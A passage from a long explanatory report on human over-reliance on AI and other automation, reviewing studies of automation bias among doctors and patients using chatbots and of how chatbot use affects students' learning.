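4. Usually nothing bad happens, because the software was right. This makes the pharmacist even more inclined to skip the next check.
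5. Eventually the software misses a dangerous combination, and the pharmacist approves it.

The pharmacist will probably check more for a while after finding out about the error, but if nobody notices it, the pharmacist will count it as another success for the software.

Asking people whether they checked can be misleading, because someone can look at the information that contradicts the machine and still not register it. But more checking seems to help on average. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) linked less checking to more errors.

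Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But Goddard and colleagues list training among the things that reduce automation bias. Training may reduce errors without preventing them entirely, so the two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Goddard's thesis also found that training had clearer benefits for complacency than for automation bias, on which studies disagreed.

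Experience at the task probably gives partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions presented as an AI's cut inexperienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82% to 46%. But one study in Goddard's review found that people who had used a particular system for longer monitored it less well. So a senior lawyer may catch more of a chatbot's mistakes than a trainee would, but fewer after a year of using it than at first.

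### When is it reasonable to stop checking?

Attention is limited, and some checks are not worth making. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company approves letters that an AI drafts. Reading a letter carefully costs 5 in the clerk's time, and catches 60% of errors. Every error that gets through costs the clerk 200, in rework and trouble with the boss. The expected benefit of a check is

$$B = p \times c \times L$$

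where $p$ is the share of letters with an error, $c$ is the share of errors that the clerk catches, and $L$ is the loss from an error. If 10% of letters contain an error, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.6 × 200 = 12 to the clerk, which is more than the 5 it costs. If only 1% do, it is worth 1.2, and a self-interested clerk will stop.

But customers lose money too when a letter is wrong. Say that each error costs everyone together 2,000, including the clerk's 200.

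| Letters with an error | Worth of a check to the clerk | Worth of a check to everyone | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 120 | 5 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 1.2 | 5 |

With these numbers, the clerk stops checking when the error rate falls below about 4.2%, while everyone together would want the checks to continue until it falls to about 0.4%. At 1%, a check is still worth 12 to everyone together, so the clerk's decision to stop does harm. At 0.1%, a check isn't worth making for anyone. The clerk stops in both cases, so we can only tell whether stopping is reasonable or harmful if we know the error rate and who bears the losses from errors.

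This gap means that a better AI can lead to worse letters. If 5% of drafts contain an error, a check is worth 6 to the clerk, so the clerk reads every letter and 2% go out wrong. If an update cuts the error rate to 3%, a check is worth only 3.6, so the clerk stops reading and 3% go out wrong. A larger improvement, to an error rate of 1%, would make up for the lost checks, because only 1% of letters would go out wrong, compared with 2% before the update.

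The clerk also has to learn the error rate. If 5% of letters contain an error and the clerk catches 60% of those, the clerk will find nothing wrong in 50 letters about 22% of the time, so a clean run of 50 is weak evidence that it is safe to stop checking. Even if the error rate is 0.1%, it makes sense to read an occasional letter, because a software change could raise the rate and a clerk who never looks won't find out.

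Finally, the 60% catch rate is unlikely to stay fixed. If errors become so rare that the clerk's attention drifts and the catch rate halves, the value to everyone of a check at a 1% error rate falls from 12 to 6, barely more than the check costs.

### Is "complacency" just a label for bad luck?

When an operator misses a fault and an accident follows, investigators can easily blame complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel objected in 2004 that this explains very little. Saying that the operator did not look because of complacency is close to saying that the operator did not look, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would disprove it.

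Moray and Inagaki had made a more precise objection in 2000. To show that someone monitored too little, we need to know how much monitoring would have been best. An operator with six gauges cannot look at all of them all the time. If the best plan is to check a reliable gauge every ten minutes, an operator who follows it will still miss some faults that last two minutes. So a missed fault doesn't show that the operator did anything wrong.

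*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this objection. Its model calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and penalizes departures from it. In earlier experimental data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas we would expect growing complacency to make them less efficient.

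Parasuraman and Manzey call a person complacent only if that person monitors an automated system less than some standard or optimal level and this visibly affects performance. Researchers can measure monitoring without waiting for an accident, by recording which information people look at before they accept a machine's advice. Hindsight also cannot explain why Skitka's students missed far more events with the computer than other students did without it.

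Still, a difference between groups shows only that automation changes how people monitor. Whether they monitor too little depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm a missed error would do, which experimenters seldom measure. The objection seems right about most accident reports, and it is a good reason to define complacency by the error rate and the stakes. But it does not apply to the clearest cases, such as the New Mexico murder appeal, where the lawyer did no checking even though any plausible estimate of the effort and harm would have required some.

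### What carries over to chatbots?

A chatbot user is in some ways better placed than Bainbridge's operator, because asking a question, reading the answer and deciding what to do with it is more engaging than watching a dial that rarely moves. The half-hour limit on vigilance probably matters little for someone reading a short reply, but it is more relevant to someone watching an AI agent work through a long task.

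Chatbot users are worse off in another respect, because checking takes them much longer. Skitka's students could check the computer by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate. Chatbot users have no such instrument, so they have to find a source and read it. If students neglected a check that took a second, we should expect people to skip checks that take ten minutes.

A chatbot also gives no warning when it makes a mistake. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because people find it hard to notice a slow or partial failure. An invented court decision looks just like a real one, and nothing in a summary shows that a clause has been left out.

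The errors can also be anywhere in the text. Suppose each sentence in a report has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A reader who checks a few sentences will probably find them all correct, and may conclude that the report is fine. But a report of 40 sentences has a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

In the 1993 experiment, people stayed alert when the automation's reliability varied. Chatbots' reliability also varies a great deal, as Currie and Barry's exam results showed. But this variation is unlikely to keep users alert in the same way, because chatbots write just as fluently on the topics they handle badly, so users notice the variation only if they check.

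When people have little else to go on, they judge an answer by how it looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

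*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people also trusted chatbot answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. The study compared answers with no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Trust is not the same as reliance, and the participants had little to lose by being wrong, but the result suggests why a filing full of invented cases can look well researched to the lawyer who signs it.

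Fluent text may make automation bias worse than older machines did, but this is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that none of the clinical studies it identified had tested directly. A proper test would present the same wrong advice either as a plain recommendation or as a polished explanation, and compare how often people followed each. There is already direct evidence that language models can mislead professionals, including a randomised trial with physicians cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

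## Do doctors and patients notice when a chatbot is wrong?

Doctors catch some of a chatbot's mistakes and follow many of the others. Members of the public also do badly with chatbots, but often because they leave out important symptoms or ignore a correct answer, which is not over-reliance. Medicine has the best randomised evidence on consequential decisions made with AI, because researchers can write a case with a known diagnosis and control the advice people get about it.

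### Planted errors

The main trial with physicians took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (Qazi et al., 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). In it, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They were free to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as their usual references.

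Half the doctors got GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians who didn't know which advice each doctor had received then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

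| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The differences are larger than simple subtraction would give because the researchers adjusted them statistically. The intervals are from the trial's preprint, but the trial has since appeared in the journal NEJM AI.

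These averages mix altered and unaltered cases. If they cover all six, and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, doctors with the flawed advice got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the altered cases, and the other group in about 90%. On that estimate, the doctors with flawed advice avoided most of the planted errors but still made about four times as many wrong diagnoses in those cases as the other group. Some may have avoided the errors without noticing them, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

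In the trial, a 20-hour course did not prevent the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial cannot show how much the course helped, because it included no untrained doctors. A later section covers a second trial from the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested warnings about doubtful advice.

### Wrong advice compared with what?

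Both groups in Pakistan had a chatbot, so the 14 points measure the harm of wrong advice compared with good advice, not the effect of giving doctors a chatbot. Doctors with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong may still do better than doctors without one.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, did include a comparison group without AI. Its 58 doctors had also received AI training. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. That gain is about twice the loss in the trial with planted errors, which suggests that doctors might do better with a chatbot that is wrong in half of all cases than without one.

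I would not put much weight on that comparison between trials, however.

Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in one trial and 71.4% in the other, so the cases, the marking or the doctors must have differed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues that also found almost no benefit. In that trial, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it.

The chatbot was also wrong in half the cases, which is more often than most doctors would see in practice. If the loss is proportional to the number of errors, a chatbot that is wrong in one case out of twenty would lower doctors' scores by 1.4 points on average instead of 14. But people check less when a machine is usually right, so each error might mislead more of them.

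AI error rates vary a lot with the task, but they can exceed a third even when researchers don't plant any errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations (36%). The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better.

Natural errors also tend to come in cases that are hard for doctors. When doctors could see the copilot's wrong suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time. Doctors in a comparison group, who could not see the AI's suggestions, still made the same mistake 40% of the time. Seeing the wrong suggestion therefore added about 16 percentage points, though this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 0.89 to 5.19). The estimate is close to the 12 points that Goddard found for older computer aids.

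The trial with planted errors needed a similar comparison. A third group of doctors, given the same six cases without AI, would have shown how many doctors make mistakes on them unaided and whether using the flawed chatbot was worse than using none.

### Is "automation bias" the right name?

In a reply to Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that any inaccurate information misleads clinicians, so automation bias may be the wrong name for the effect. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result will also make worse diagnoses, and few people would attribute that to a bias towards machines.

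To test whether doctors are more easily swayed by a chatbot than by a colleague, researchers would have to give two groups of doctors the same wrong advice, telling one group that it came from a chatbot and the other that it came from a colleague. If both groups followed it equally often, the chatbot would have no special influence. Comparing doctors who use AI with a group without it would not settle the question.

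In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run a similar test with chest X-rays. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

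Wrong advice made both radiologists and other doctors much less accurate, and its supposed source made no detectable difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not protect them from its mistakes. Some doctors resisted wrong advice much better than others. Among radiologists, 28% rejected it both times, while another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected it both times and 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times.

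These results support the reply, at least for X-rays. A chatbot that explains itself at length and answers follow-up questions might be more persuasive than short advice, so someone should repeat the test with chatbots. The name also fits only if the doctors let the advice replace their own search for evidence, which a low score does not show. A doctor may have looked for evidence, weighed the advice carefully and still found it convincing.

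The name matters when choosing a remedy. If doctors are equally vulnerable to bad advice from any source, practice at testing advice in general may help more than a course on the weaknesses of chatbots. Chatbots still deserve attention because one faulty model can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors. Gaube and colleagues also note that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while software can show its answer first.

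Doctors sometimes seem to sense when AI advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that separated correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, but in some studies people followed it less often than correct advice, or felt less confident after receiving it. A doctor who feels uneasy about an answer could treat that as a reason to check it.

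When an AI misses something, nothing in its output prompts the doctor to doubt it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. Where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but a drop this large suggests that readers took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

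### Sixty patients and a useless label

In two online experiments with 223 doctors, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop following a faulty AI system if they could see how their patients fared. The AI only labelled each patient as highly or barely sensitive to a drug, and was not a chatbot.

Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, 30 with each label. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug, which was still under development, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were useless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

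| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

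In the first experiment, the label led doctors to withhold a useful drug from people who needed it. If doctors had treated the "barely sensitive" patients as often as the others, about five more of every 30 would have recovered. But the doctors' average rating of the drug for these patients was almost exactly right. They instead overrated the drug for patients with the favourable label.

Chance cannot explain an average gap of more than 18 points, because it would favour one label for some doctors and the other label for others. With so few patients, though, chance could have given an individual doctor the impression that the labels worked.

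The second experiment is more worrying because the drug did nothing. A typical doctor treated about 11 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients and left about 19 untreated. About 70% recovered with or without the drug, yet the doctors rated it 47 out of 100 for this group. The label cannot fully explain that rating. People often credit a treatment when many patients recover, without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

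One reason to be cautious about these results is that the researchers recruited the doctors through an online platform and relied on them to report their own profession. The participants also knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and someone who assumed that thousands of earlier patients supported the labels might sensibly give 60 new patients little weight. This could justify following the labels at first, but it is a weak justification for the ratings in the second experiment, because the instructions said that the drug was unproven.

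The experiments also don't show that AI was the cause. Neither included a group whose labels came from a human expert, and Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public in 2025. In the first experiment, doctors' attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on how they used the drug. This again fits the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

Doctors in real hospitals have a harder time learning from results, because outcomes arrive late or not at all. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. The program warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which recounts the case, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and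 so cannot judge a system's accuracy across a population.

### What happens when patients ask?

Patients have less medical knowledge than doctors to check an answer against, and they also have to decide what to tell the chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. They had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

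The researchers assigned some people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of a situation, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people using the same models did so less than 35% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models.

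| Stage | How often a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| Model given the full situation | 91% to 99% |
| Model in conversation with a person | 66% to 73% |
| Person's final answer | Less than 35% |

The first drop happened largely because people gave the models incomplete information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left little room for a better answer. The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer first and then added wrong ones.

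The second drop is mostly under-reliance, where people left out a relevant condition that the model had suggested. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, so longer lists had a better chance. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, while people listed 1.33.

These figures also give a rough estimate of over-reliance. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those people listed. If every condition people listed had come from the chatbot, they would have accepted about 69% of its correct suggestions and 56% of its wrong ones. That gap is 13 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect judge. Some of the conditions were probably people's own ideas, so the true gap could be different, but people were clearly poor at telling good suggestions from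 bad ones.

However, the scoring did not penalize people for accepting a wrong condition if their list also included a right one. The main result, that people did far worse than the models alone, is therefore mainly evidence of poor communication and ignored answers. It does not prove that the public believes whatever a chatbot says.

Over-reliance matters more when people decide what to do. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A model correctly advised one to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who followed that second piece of advice at home could die, and would have no way of knowing that a slightly different message had produced the opposite answer. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others noticed mistakes and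 steered the conversation away from them, and one held back information to test the model's suggestions.

The models were much worse at choosing the right level of care than at naming conditions. On their own, they chose correctly 56.3% of the time, so even people who always followed their advice would have made many wrong decisions. People using the models chose correctly at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

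Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Better medical knowledge should improve advice about when to seek care. It would help less with identifying conditions, because the old models already did so nearly every time when they had all the facts. A chatbot would help more with this task by asking about missing symptoms and stating its main conclusion clearly.

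Exam scores cannot show whether a new model does this. The researchers compared people's results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Patients simulated by a language model did not work well as a replacement for human participants either. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict which situations real people would find difficult.

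### Results from working clinics

People may be more careful with real patients than with written cases, where no one can be harmed. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports the largest field trial among these studies, which took place in 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, non-physicians who diagnose and treat patients, to use electronic records with or without help from a language model. They saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

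Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. A large short-term harm is unlikely, because even at the unfavourable end of the interval, the model would have caused fewer than two extra failures per 1,000 patients. An independent review of adverse events also found no sign of a safety problem.

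This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it does not show that the officers caught the model's mistakes. The model may have made few serious ones, or its good advice may have offset the harm from its bad advice. Most patients in both groups recovered, so a rare dangerous error would barely change the average, and a missed cancer might not show up within 14 days.

According to an article by Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Like the database of court filings, these claims can include only errors that somebody noticed.

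## Does leaning on a chatbot reduce what people learn and can do alone?

People who let a chatbot do their work usually learn less, and several studies have found that they do worse when they later work without it. People who use one for explanations or practice often learn as much as others, or more. It is less certain whether professionals lose skills they already have.

Studies of this question measure performance with AI, unassisted performance soon afterwards, or lasting skill, and one can improve while another declines. For example, a student who practises algebra with a chatbot on Monday morning could get full marks, but those marks measure what the student and the chatbot can do together. The same student could then fail both a test without the chatbot that afternoon, which measures what they learned, and an exam in June, which measures what they retained.

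AI users can also score lower than other people without having lost any ability. If everyone starts at 30% and AI users reach 50% while the others reach 60%, the AI users have learned something, though less than they could have. Trattner (2026) stresses this distinction in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* because many studies compare groups without showing that anyone got worse.

Many of the results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of about 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to roughly the 60th percentile.

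### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known experiment is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025). Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths problems. Some used GPT-4 in a plain chat window, some used a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some had no AI. They all then took an exam without AI.

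| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor with hints | 127% higher | Little or no loss |

Students with the plain version used it as what the researchers called a "crutch". The tutor version prevented most of the harm. Its users did more than twice as well during practice but had no clear advantage in the exam, so good marks with AI were a poor guide to learning even with the better tool.

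Students took the exam in the same 90-minute session, so the experiment shows what they had learned that day but doesn't show how they would do at the end of the year. The chat window also had the practice questions already loaded, which made it unusually easy to ask for an answer.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three similar experiments with American adults recruited online. In each one, some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

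| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass without knowing fractions. Together with an attention check, this removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipped problems could be due to chance.

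The evidence that using AI lowered scores right afterwards is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people give up, although the reading experiment found both. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, so some who skipped questions may have just wanted to finish a paid survey. It is unclear whether they would give up as easily on something they cared about.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group without AI, who solved 77%. This doesn't prove that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it solved 89%, although they had received no more help than the comparison group, so these two groups probably differed in ability or motivation.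 The groups' scores on the earlier test were similar, but it had only three easy questions.

### Homework in one Chinese county

The largest reported losses come from ordinary schoolwork over a much longer period. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for 30 months. In a June 2025 survey, students reported when they had started using AI, and about 80% had done so by then. The local education bureau supplied their homework and exam results.

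The researchers compared each student's change in scores after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among students who never started. If AI users' scores fall from 100 to 80 while the others' stay at 100, the estimated effect is a 20% loss. Because the researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, the estimate is reliable only if both groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The two groups' scores were nearly identical before the AI users started, which supports that assumption.

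After about six months of AI use, students' homework scores were 18% higher and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores fell more slowly in the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of material. Among students who had used AI for two years or more, scores were 24% lower in the high school exam and 18% lower in the college exam. The average loss among all users was about 7%.

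About 81% of AI users got high marks on their homework and finished it faster than even quick students without AI, which suggests that AI was doing the work. This group accounted for most of the exam losses. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little on the exam.

Something else that changed when a student took up AI may explain the drop in scores. For example, a student who gets a phone may install an AI app and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fall this sharply for other reasons. Only five students who were not using AI had a comparable drop over six months, even though almost no one used AI at first. This is a good reply, and scores also fell by a similar 23% on county-wide exams, which a student's own teacher could not make easier.

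Even so, the direction of the result is more believable than its exact size. The estimate is 1.4 SD, or around half that by the more usual method of comparing students within one subject, while a typical educational experiment changes scores by about 0.1 SD. The starting dates also come from students' memories, and the evidence on entrance exams is weaker because students sit them only once or twice.

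*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), an American study, offers similar evidence using a different method. The researchers used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by McGraw Hill, where several of them work. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and adjust a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. There was no such change among Grade 5 students or in response times on supervised tests.

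In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Students who would otherwise have got 70% right would get about 64% right. The interval runs from a 44% fall in the odds to a 2% fall, so the loss could be tiny. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A change in the curriculum could hardly explain why students got worse at word problems only in supervised tests, so chatbots are the most likely explanation, although the records do not show who used one.

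### When students learned more

A plain chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the computer rooms, chosen at random, allowed AI and had ChatGPT open on every screen. The others allowed only ordinary websites and reading material.

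On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students from the AI rooms scored about 63.5% and the others 56.3%, a difference of 0.28 SD. On a surprise test a week later, the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD, although chance could produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Their new essays, written without AI, were also slightly better.

Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, because students in the AI rooms broke the rules of the first test more often. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session a week later, so its smaller result is more trustworthy.

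The researchers also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Most of the students who used it asked for explanations, and their test scores were still above the comparison group's a week later. A few had it write for them. Their first essays were rated 1.5 SD above the comparison group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better than anyone else's. This fits the results from China, but these writers were only 9% of the students who used AI, probably six or seven people, and they had chosen to use it that way. Showing that their gains fade faster would take a bigger experiment.

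Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), in contrast to the loss among the Turkish students. But many of these experiments tested tools with special restrictions or prompts, so the average does not describe what happens when a teenager uses an ordinary chatbot at home.

The largest randomised trial in universities found a similar gain. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to build AI tools for their own courses, mostly in statistics, data analysis and related subjects. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, some of which got their tools at once and others a term later. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that answered with questions, and simulated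 clients for students to interview. Most made students attempt a problem before seeing an answer.

Exam scores without AI rose by 0.26 SD when each class counted equally (95% interval 0.02 to 0.51) and by 0.32 SD when each student counted equally. Attendance and other signs of engagement did not change detectably. Li and colleagues credit the gain to letting instructors design the tools, but the trial had no group with a centrally designed tool, so that explanation is untested. Instructors who spend weeks rethinking a course may also teach it better. Students in both groups could presumably use ChatGPT on their own. If so, the trial compared a course with a good AI tool to a course where students found their own.

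### Three tutor trials

A tutor that refuses to give answers seems the natural way to stop students from copying them. Of three school trials of AI tutors, one found a sizeable gain, one a small gain and one a mixed result.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reported a sizeable gain in maths scores in Sierra Leone. The study covered 1,763 students in 48 classes, half of which used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Scores rose by 0.26 SD (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49). Students mainly sought a direct answer in only 5% of conversations, and 2% of Gemini's messages gave one. Google makes the product, but an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used it. The other classes had no tablets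 or computers for these lessons, so part of the gain could come from the novelty of the devices or from working in pairs.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Students who were behind in maths practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as would be expected from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students hardly used the tutor. The typical student messaged it on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that most students "don't use it that way".

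The mixed result comes from the same Tennessee school district. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, more than 6,000 middle-school students practised maths on a different platform, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. Because they had AI help while answering, their higher accuracy does not show that they learned more.

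### What could explain the differences?

| Study | Who decided how to use the AI? | Random? | Latest test | Effect on that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Students | Yes | Same session | 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Participants | Yes | Minutes later | 0.20 SD lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Students, in a fixed time | Yes | One week | 0.21 SD higher |
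| Strömberg and colleagues, monthly exams | Students | No | Months later | 20% lower |
| Li and colleagues | Instructors | Yes | End of term | 0.26 SD higher |
| Google and Fab AI | Teachers | Yes | After about two months | 0.26 SD higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Students, with a tutor that withheld answers | Yes | Up to two years | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher a year |

The most convincing explanation is that AI harms learning when it replaces the learner's effort and helps when it supports that effort. Comparing people who chose to ask for hints with people who chose to ask for answers can't prove this, because the groups may differ in other ways. But Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned learners to be steered towards different ways of using the same AI, for example by making it withhold answers or by requiring students to take notes. In four of them, learners steered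 towards doing more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher afterwards. The other two found no clear difference. One of those relied on written advice, which led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

Effort also explains why Middlebury students gained from an ordinary chatbot. They had to stay for the full session, and students with and without AI spent about the same time on the task. Those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. The Chinese students could stop as soon as they finished their homework, and AI saved them 19 minutes per assignment. The exam results suggest that few used that time to do more maths, though a student who did might well learn more than one without AI.

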